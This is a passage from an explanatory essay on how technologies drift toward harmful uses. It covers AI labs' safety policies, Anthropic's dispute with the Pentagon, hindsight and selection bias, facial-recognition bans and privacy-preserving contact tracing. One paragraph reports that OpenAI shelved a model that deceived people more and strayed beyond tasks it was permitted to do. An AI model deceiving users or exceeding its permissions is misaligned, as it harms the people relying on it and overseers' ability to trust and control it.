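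The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds nonbinding public safety goals and risk reports on Anthropic's models every three to six months, some with outside review. The old policy pushed Anthropic to build filters against biological and chemical weapons requests, which it switched on in May 2025. Within months of the old policy's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish them. This is good evidence that rivals will copy a careful company when doing so requires little sacrifice. But Anthropic could not keep its own promise to stop, and no rival adopted a workable one.

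OpenAI also changed its public commitments. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the charter's promise to assist another project instead of racing it, along with a cap on investors' returns. The company removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise to stop competing. Altman instead expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the charter because it doesn't say what would start such a period, but it also covers cases where OpenAI is in the lead, whereas the charter's 2018 promise applied only if a rival was ahead.

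### Speed and restraint in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff examined unpublished performance data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

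METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. On those figures, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that help. But the estimate depends heavily on method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports results between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier research. Even the lower figures mean Anthropic is getting faster, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this in the next year.

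Competition also limited what METR could publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, but outsiders must now trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence for them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

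On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Nine days later it sold shares to the public for the first time, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest listing ever. It ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The Guardian had reported in September that Anthropic's listing document warned investors of existential risks to humanity.

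A stock market listing adds to organisational momentum, because thousands of employees now own shares they can sell and investors who paid for growth will want it. Anthropic prepared for this by creating a trust that can appoint a majority of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. It's too early to tell whether the trust would still support slowing down if that meant a large fall in the share price.

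Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought training should stop, while others thought the problems were fixable. Employees were also debating whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. METR's finding supports this, since an unreleased model can still speed up research on its successor.

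OpenAI gave the clearest recent example of restraint. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to tasks it had permission to do. Shelving a finished product costs money and gives competitors an opening. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and holding back one model for failing its tests is a much smaller step than slowing the development of new ones.

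### Claude joins the military

OpenAI promised in its charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity, and its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. It deleted that phrase from the policy in January 2024, and by December it was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones. In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon that let American intelligence and defence agencies use Claude on systems cleared for secret data, to search large collections of information and find patterns in them.

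Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained his reasoning the month before in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, including its military uses, so that autocracies could not use it to dominate the world. This applies the argument for being at the frontier to countries instead of companies, and it has the same weakness, because an American lead may push China to hurry. But Anthropic made this choice deliberately and in public, so it doesn't fit Koops's definition of function creep, which requires a change that people hardly notice.

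In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, whose sales were already running at several billion dollars a year, the money probably mattered less than influence and a place in government systems.

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude through Palantir's software. Claude's role in the raid isn't publicly known. A Pentagon official told Axios that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that suggested disapproval. Anthropic denied raising specific operations with the Pentagon.

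### "Any lawful use"

A dispute over the contract's terms followed. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted nearly all military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei opposed autonomous weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person, although he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A limit to "lawful" use therefore protected people less than it seemed to. In Singapore, similarly, the Criminal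 Procedure Code had allowed police to demand contact-tracing records.

The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to do either of these things, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private company having a say, on the grounds that elected leaders and Congress are answerable for how the armed forces fight, that nobody elected Amodei, and that a bomber's manufacturer doesn't approve its missions. Officials also feared that a disagreement over the wording could interrupt an operation. The Washington Post reported that one official asked what would happen if the military needed Claude against an incoming nuclear missile, and came away believing that the military would have to phone Anthropic first. Anthropic disputed this account.

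If neither side wanted the two forbidden uses, a written ban should have been easy to agree on. The disagreement was over who would decide what counted as surveillance or full autonomy in doubtful cases. The government's argument is strong here, because a company that can interpret a contract during a war has some power over the war. Anthropic also has a strong argument where the law has gaps, since a contract may be the only limit on a use that Congress hasn't yet considered. Anthropic's exceptions were also narrow, and it did not object to Claude's work on target lists in Iran, where a person formally approved each strike.

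On 24 February, the day that Anthropic published its revised safety policy, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the terms. The Pentagon threatened either to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by treating Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it. He refused the terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which the government had previously reserved for firms with links to foreign adversaries.

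OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks that night. Altman said it contained the same two limits, but OpenAI had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and relied largely on existing law and technical controls to enforce the limits. He later admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google followed in the spring. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but the Pentagon still had several suppliers.

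Getting rid of Claude was harder than finding another company. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it, and a senior official had complained to Axios that removing it would be painful. American forces attacked Iran the day after the order, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets. Claude had been on the Pentagon's classified networks for little more than a year, but it was already too entrenched to remove at once.

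Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, and in August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it could not alter or switch off a model once it was running on the Pentagon's classified systems. But a developer shapes a model's behavior through training, before the military receives it, so the government's concern applies even if the developer has no access afterward. The same reasoning would apply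 to any company that trains a model, including the ones that replaced Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

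## How common the pattern is, and whether the intentions were good

People know about the atomic bomb, Project Maven and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon because something went wrong or looked likely to. Such cases can show how a well-meant technology turns harmful, but not how often, because nobody has counted the well-meant projects that did no harm. Kalluri and colleagues counted patents that could be used for surveillance, but did not count harms.

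### What a fair count would need

Suppose someone lists every technology project a government paid for in one decade, and checks thirty years later what became of each. The result might look like this, using invented numbers.

| Aim at the start | Did serious harm | Mostly useful | All projects | Share that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Military | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

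Of the 70 harmful projects, 50 began with benign aims. But only 1 in 20 projects with benign aims did harm, and the military projects were four times as likely to do so.

Uneven coverage distorts the picture further. Suppose journalists and historians write about four in five of the harmful projects but only one in ten of the useful ones. Their readers will hear of 40 well-meant projects that went wrong and 95 that didn't, and will put the failure rate at about 30 per cent. That is about six times the true rate of 5 per cent, even if every story is accurate.

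The Global Positioning System (GPS) is one of the 80 useful military projects. The Pentagon started it in 1973 so that its forces could navigate and aim weapons precisely. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan's government then promised that civil aircraft could use GPS once it was ready. The Pentagon deliberately kept the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, but farmers, ambulance crews and anyone with a phone now rely on it.

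The internet also began with military money. It grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded and that linked its first computers in 1969. ARPA's managers mainly wanted researchers in different places to share expensive computers. The goal of surviving a nuclear war, which people often attribute to ARPA, came from separate work by Paul Baran at RAND.

Both examples are hard to classify. GPS guides bombs as well as ambulances, and it produces many of the location records that brokers sell to the government. The internet carries tracking cookies. The military funded the ARPANET, though the network's purpose was hardly military. Project Maven would go in a different row depending on whether the count used the aims of Google's engineers or Robert Work's. Anyone making the count would have to set rules for such cases before looking at the results.

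The famous cases are still worth studying. Air-crash investigators have made flying much safer by examining crashes, even though they ignore nearly all the flights that land. But they also know what a normal flight looks like, and accounts of entrenchment rarely describe the technologies that became entrenched and did little harm. Stephenson's railway gauge locked in, the dam at Muscle Shoals had momentum, and thousands of people each built a small part of GPS, yet few people mind the results. Path dependence, momentum and many hands would keep a good system in place as firmly as a bad one. To find out what makes harm more likely, researchers would have to compare similar projects that ended differently, such as Singapore's contact-tracing app and the apps whose developers designed them to prevent reuse.

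### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who sorts old projects already knows how they turned out, and this changes what seems to have been foreseeable. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four ways it might have ended. He randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the account. Each of the others also read a final sentence that presented a different ending as what had really happened, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been.

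| What the final sentence said | Average chance given to a British victory | Average chance given to a Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|
| No final sentence | 33.8% | 21.3% |
| The British won (true) | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| The Gurkhas won (false) | 30.3% | 38.4% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an ending had happened rated it as more likely than students who didn't know the ending did. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

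The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. One of the twelve statements in the Gurkha account was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version, students who thought the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who didn't know the ending rated it at 4.28. Similarly, a warning that looks decisive now may have been one remark among a dozen when someone made it.

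Telling people to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, the gap was still 9.2 points. When another 94 guessed how students who didn't know the ending had answered, the gap was 8.7 points.

Fischhoff calculated that believing an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose that someone in June 2020 would have put the chance of Singapore's police getting the contact-tracing records at one in five. After learning that the police had got them, the same person would, by Fischhoff's estimate, think the chance had been one in three. That shift would be unfair to the minister who made the promise, but it wouldn't make a remote possibility look obvious.

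The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a web page that tracks attempts to repeat the study, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues tested 890 people in 2021 and found a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations when they combined all their comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, has a nearly identical title and almost the same wording for its result, so it may well use the same Brazilian data.

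Hindsight can't affect a warning written beforehand, such as those in the 1997 cookie standard and the Franck report. Selection remains a problem, though, because people reprint the warnings that came true. Edwardian commissioners also put a warning about motor cars in writing, but their main worry was dust.

Builders' memories of their own doubts are less reliable. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the students remembered having given events they believed had happened a higher chance than they had. An engineer who recalls having been uneasy all along may be making the same honest mistake.

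### Stories of regret

In "The Prodigal Techbro" (The Conversationalist, 2020), Maria Farrell, a writer who has long worked with digital-rights groups, compares tech executives who turn against their former employers to the prodigal son in the Bible. The son starves in a pigsty before he goes home, where he expects to live as a servant. The executives go straight from a well-paid job to book deals, think-tank money and newspaper columns as experts on the harm, while campaigners who saw it years earlier get little attention.

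Farrell's main example is Ross Lajeunesse, Google's former head of international relations, who left in 2019 and wrote that the company had changed. Farrell replies that Google was already avoiding taxes and disregarding privacy when Lajeunesse joined in 2008, and that it had merely begun to treat some insiders the way it had always treated outsiders. Farrell also thinks the story of founders losing their "purity of intent" leads to the convenient remedy of restoring the original mission and putting the engineers back in charge.

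Farrell calls these men generally thoughtful and well-meaning, so his essay doesn't show that their good intentions were invented. It also argues from a few examples, which leaves it open to the same doubt about selection as the stories it criticises. Insiders also know things that campaigners can't. Much of what is known about why scientists stayed at Los Alamos comes from people who regretted staying, and Wilson and Feynman blamed themselves more plainly than Farrell's executives do. Still, the essay gives good reason to be careful with any account in which the builder meant well and somebody else caused the harm, such as Gatling's letter expressing his hope for smaller armies.

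### Harm "by design"

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, argue that some AI systems enable authoritarian practices "by design", in democracies as well as dictatorships. They compared six systems, following each through ten stages, from the first idea through procurement, testing and launch to its present state. They used public material, including audits, procurement notices, news investigations and leaked screenshots, and examined most of it in July and August 2025.

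| System | Where | Official purpose | What Sania and colleagues object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock's plate cameras | United States | Fighting crime | Vague reasons for searches, and informal sharing that gets round state laws |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects | Wide police discretion and no specific regulation |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
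| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifying militants | A 10 per cent error rate and hurried human checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Security | Pooled data on Uyghurs that police use to detain them |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police use against protesters |

Sania and colleagues found no neat division between democracies and autocracies in the troubling features, though they had expected one. Police in the United States, Britain, China and Russia all use systems that combine many databases. Human checks were also weak in more than one country. Israel's army says that analysts verify Lavender's targets against international law and its own rules, but investigative reporters found that some spent only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. American police officers similarly defeat a safeguard when they type a vague reason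 for a Flock search.

"By design" is a strong phrase for this evidence, because Sania and colleagues use it for decisions about deployment as well as engineering. Moscow presented Sfera as a modern way to pay. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, and they also arrested past protesters before public holidays. The police may have planned this from the start or noticed an opportunity later. Sania and colleagues can't tell which, because they found little about how most of the systems were designed or tested. The intent behind the Chinese platform is clearer, because its cameras run software that detects Uyghur faces, a category that had to be included deliberately.

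The comparison also can't show how common such systems are. Sania and colleagues chose only systems that could count as surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and left the study of features that limit harm to later research. They accept that six cases don't support wide generalisations. Finding the same feature in two countries reveals little about how much harm it does in each. Flock and the Chinese platform both combine data from many sources, but only the Chinese one contributes to mass detention, which suggests that the type of government greatly affects the harm.

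### The low bridges of Long Island

Decades earlier, the American political theorist Langdon Winner made a more general claim in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), arguing that a design can settle a dispute about power before anyone uses the finished thing. His best-known example is Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks from the 1920s onwards. About 200 bridges over Moses's Long Island parkways were unusually low. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Following Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses built them low to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from places like Jones Beach, his showpiece park.

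The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found this story much weaker than its popularity suggests. It rested on two interviews, with the engineer Sidney Shapiro and the planner Lee Koppelman, and Koppelman spoke almost half a century after the event. Joerges knew of no earlier source for Moses's motive. American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep them out, and higher ones would have cost much more. Visitors could also reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges still called Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel" and acknowledged that he had blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach. In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied setting out to disprove Winner's account.

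Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella later compared the heights of 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the period, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. This answers Joerges's best argument, since a general ban on buses would explain low bridges everywhere but not why Moses built his lower than other people's. Caro also quotes Shapiro as saying that Moses expected politicians to lift the ban one day and knew that a bridge is harder to change than a law, so if Shapiro remembered correctly, Moses was using entrenchment on purpose.

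Even so, the measurements show only that Moses probably wanted to keep buses out. He may have wanted to exclude their passengers or to protect the scenery. Winner has since pointed to Moses's other roads, parks, housing and swimming pools as evidence that he quietly accepted segregation. This makes it more plausible that he meant the bridges to exclude people, but doesn't prove it.

Two cases that get less attention support Winner's argument better. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 installing new moulding machines in his Chicago reaping-machine factory. The moulding machines produced worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then they had let him replace the skilled workers who had organised a union. McCormick had said he wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men".

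The other case is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Two scholars who studied the dispute concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed decades of agricultural research that had favoured large farms. Farmers used the harvester exactly as its designers intended, so the harm didn't depend on a new user or a new purpose.

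### What would settle a case

Documents from before the outcome are better evidence of intent than later recollections, and the most useful ones show which alternatives the builders turned down. Lou Montulli's decision not to give browsers a permanent number is strong evidence that he meant well, though it doesn't excuse the browser companies that ignored the 1997 standard. Winner cites the historian David Noble's work on two ways to automate machine tools, which used similar components but had very different effects on the power of workers on the shop floor.

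A rejected design is the strongest evidence of someone's intentions when it would have worked as well and cost no more. McCormick's choice is strong evidence because the old method made better castings for less money. Moses could have built low bridges just to save money, since higher ones cost more. The NSA's decision to leave out ThinThread's encryption falls somewhere between, because former officials disagree about how hard it would have been to include.

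Contracts and internal minutes can show what a sponsor wanted before the public heard about it. The Military Policy Committee's minutes do this for the atomic bomb. An early Maven document that mentioned choosing targets would do the same for the Pentagon, and would show whether Google's engineers had a false description of their work. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude, however, shows what it wanted to be free to do, not necessarily what it planned to do. Documents also record the aims of particular people, so good evidence about a sponsor may reveal nothing about the engineers.

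Outsiders can seldom see such records. Sania and colleagues studied six cases and found that information about design and testing was missing most often, in democracies and autocracies alike. Only Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck had a fairly full public record of its design and testing. It was also the only system that officials formally shut down, citing test results that showed it did worse than the process it was supposed to replace.

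## What has stopped or redirected such systems

Amsterdam lost little by dropping SlimmeCheck. A system that works is harder to stop because somebody would miss it. People have still stopped or redirected a few, some after years of use and others before a product was finished.

### Microsoft and the phone calls

In 2021 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's counterpart to the NSA. Intelligence sources cited in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) said the unit had concluded that its own computers could not hold the phone calls of an entire population. From 2022 the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' calls in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Guardian reported that the unit had up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings, held in the Netherlands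 (*Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reprinted in the Irish Examiner). Sources told the Guardian that officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, 2026).

The staff group No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to end all ties with the Israeli military. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets revealed the store of phone calls, and nine days later Microsoft announced a second review. Protests at its headquarters followed, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four of the employees who took part, according to The National's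 *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025). On 25 September the company told staff it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

The press deserves most of the credit for that decision. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without looking at a customer's content, which it refuses to do. The staff campaign had not produced this result by itself, but it had helped prompt the first review, so the company was already under pressure when the newspaper reported its findings. Earlier refusals lacked this combination. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos under orders to hide his reason, and Google's employees ended their company's part in Maven without stopping the programme.

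Microsoft acted too late to keep the recordings out of use. The unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Microsoft's decision. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. Israeli officials said the unit had backed up the data and the military had lost no capability, though they would have had reason to say this even if it were false. Microsoft continued to sell the defence ministry software, cloud storage and translation tools.

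As with the 500 engineers, a refusal matters most when few replacements are left. Berger's sources describe a unit that needed outside data centres, and very few companies could hold so much data. If Amazon and Google had also refused, the unit would have had to build its own storage or keep fewer calls. But Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to those two companies. Both had won a government contract called Nimbus in 2021, which people in the industry believe is hard for them to cancel unilaterally. Microsoft's refusal may therefore have sent the work to suppliers that had given up much of their freedom to refuse it.

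Berger thinks cloud companies can usefully check surveillance, because courts tend to defer to security agencies. He also warns that if companies often cut off these agencies, the agencies will avoid depending on them, and he asks how well a company can judge which programmes are abusive. The Pentagon made a similar objection to Anthropic's contract limits. Microsoft's own inquiry illustrates the difficulty of judging a customer's programme, because its lawyers examined only business records and never saw what the unit had stored, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

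According to that summary, published in June 2026, Microsoft has promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. The review before signing could matter most, because a customer whose contract is declined has nothing to move to another supplier.

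### Limits on facial recognition

American police had used facial recognition for nearly two decades before the large technology companies stopped selling it to them. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, began building its system in 2001. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, and none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Campaigners and some Amazon employees asked the companies to stop supplying police, with little success until a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Within three weeks IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits.

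Cities had started a year earlier. San Francisco barred its own departments from using the technology in May 2019, and more than a dozen other cities followed. The limits have had different fates:

| Limit | What it covered | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, June 2020 | General-purpose facial recognition, for any customer | In 2023 IBM won a contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. It said this was consistent with its pledge. |
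| Amazon, June 2020 | Police use, for one year | Amazon extended it indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 the US justice department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use the same software. Amazon denied a breach. |
| Microsoft, June 2020 | Sales to US police until Congress passes a law | Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of one of its AI services in 2024. |
| San Francisco, 2019 | All city departments | The ban stayed, but police asked other forces to run searches. |
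| New Orleans, 2020 | Police use | The council allowed it for violent crimes in 2022. |
| Virginia, 2021 | Local police, unless the legislature approved | The legislature replaced the ban with rules for use in 2022. |
| California, 2020 | Police body cameras | The law expired after three years. |

Most city bans survived, including those in Boston and Portland, Oregon. Microsoft's pledge has held up best of the three corporate pledges. The other two remain in forms that allow for government customers.

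The pledges had a limited effect on police because these companies were minor suppliers. Most police forces bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Clearview had copied more than three billion photographs from the web by early 2020 and said it had over 30 billion by 2023. A police force that lost Amazon could switch to a firm that depended on police customers. The 2020 announcements probably did more by making the technology look disreputable, which helped campaigners in city councils, although the murder and the protests would have helped them anyway.

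City bans acted more directly on function creep because they made searches harder for the city's own officers, though not for officers elsewhere. In 2024 the Washington Post found that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, though none produced a match. Local officers have similarly searched Flock's records for immigration agents. In New Orleans, where the rules allowed searches only in certain cases, the Post reported in 2025 that police had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras. Still, the bans seem to have prevented routine use, which is probably most of what a city can achieve while its neighbours keep the tool.

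### A weapon that armies could spare

In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could blind people on a battlefield. The US Army had one that fitted on a rifle, and in 1995 a Chinese state company offered the ZM-87 for sale as a weapon that could injure eyes kilometres away. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been arguing for a ban since the 1980s. On 13 October 1995, countries meeting in Vienna adopted a ban as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or hit civilians indiscriminately. It took effect in July 1998.

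Countries that join the protocol may not use or transfer lasers designed "to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Permanent blindness means an uncorrectable loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200, which is roughly the ability to read at 20 feet what most people can read at 200. The ban doesn't cover blindness as a side effect of ordinary military lasers, such as rangefinders and the beams that guide bombs. Armies kept all of those devices, but they must take feasible precautions against blinding people with them.

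The ban on blinding lasers came before an arms race had properly started. Armies were under much less pressure to match their rivals' lasers than they had been with machine guns. The lasers needed a clear line of sight, and a soldier who could aim one at someone could usually shoot them instead. An army could therefore give the weapon up and lose very little, even if its enemy cheated. This may explain why some governments changed their position so easily. The American defence secretary, William Perry, announced a policy against such weapons six weeks before the vote on the ban, and the US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted version soon afterwards.

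Countries had little interest in blinding lasers when they agreed to the 1995 protocol banning them, so the protocol doesn't fully explain the absence of these weapons from later wars. It probably still helped by ending exports and giving officials a reason to reject new proposals. Armies still use dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people temporarily. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied.

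Members of the same convention have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, but the laser protocol passed under the same rule. Three differences between the weapons explain more of the deadlock.

The first is military value. Jamming the radio link often defeats a remotely controlled drone, but not one that can finish the attack by itself. The more jamming an army faces, the more it gains from autonomy, as every defence ministry has seen in Ukraine. An army that gave up such weapons while its enemy kept them could lose a battle as a result.

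Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than laser weapons. An inspector can learn a good deal about a laser's purpose from its power and wavelength. But the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on a software setting that can change overnight. A person can act at several points in a system like Maven, so diplomats would have to specify which of those points require a person and how much that person must know.

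Finally, militaries already own systems that a broad ban would cover. Since about 1980, ships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments want to give them up.

In 2023 the convention's members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026. By 2025 the group was discussing a text that would prohibit weapons no commander could use lawfully and regulate the others, but members disagreed over whether it should be binding. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, for a resolution urging the group to finish. The experts' mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but countries have not concluded one.

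Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention, as countries did over landmines. In 1996 the convention's members agreed only on modest limits, so a group of governments wrote a complete ban, which opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did. A similar treaty might stigmatise autonomous weapons, though it would start without the countries that are buying the most.

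### Contact tracing without a central store

Singapore's police could demand TraceTogether records because the government had built the system to collect them. In April 2020 Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, announced a system that could warn people of possible exposure without giving anyone a list of their contacts. Academics in several European countries had just published a very similar design, called DP-3T. The steps below follow Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) and Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020).

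1. Each phone generates a random key every day and keeps the last 14. The keys contain nothing about the phone's owner.
2. From the day's key, the phone calculates a series of identifiers, which look like random numbers, and broadcasts them over Bluetooth. It changes to a new one every 10 to 20 minutes, so a listener can't follow a phone around by its identifier.
3. Nearby phones store the identifiers they hear, together with the strength of the signal.
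4. If someone tests positive and agrees to share the result, their phone uploads its recent daily keys to a health authority's server. It doesn't upload the identifiers it has heard.
5. Every phone downloads the list of uploaded keys at least once a day. From each key it recalculates the identifiers that the infected person's phone would have broadcast, and looks for them among those it has stored.
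6. If there is a match, the phone estimates from the signal how close the two people were and for how long. It then warns its owner if the contact passes a threshold set by the health authority.

If 10,000 people report positive tests on the same day and each uploads 14 keys, every phone downloads 140,000 keys, a little over two megabytes, and calculates about 20 million identifiers to compare with its own records. A central server could do the comparison once, but millions of phones each do it separately so that no server needs a record of who met whom.

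A police officer with a court order for the server would get a list of random keys from people who had tested positive, but not their names or contacts. An officer who seized a single phone might find the identifiers it had received, but these would appear random without the other phones' daily keys. TraceTogether relied first on a minister's promise and later on a law to limit reuse. Here the health authority held no data that police could usefully demand for other purposes.

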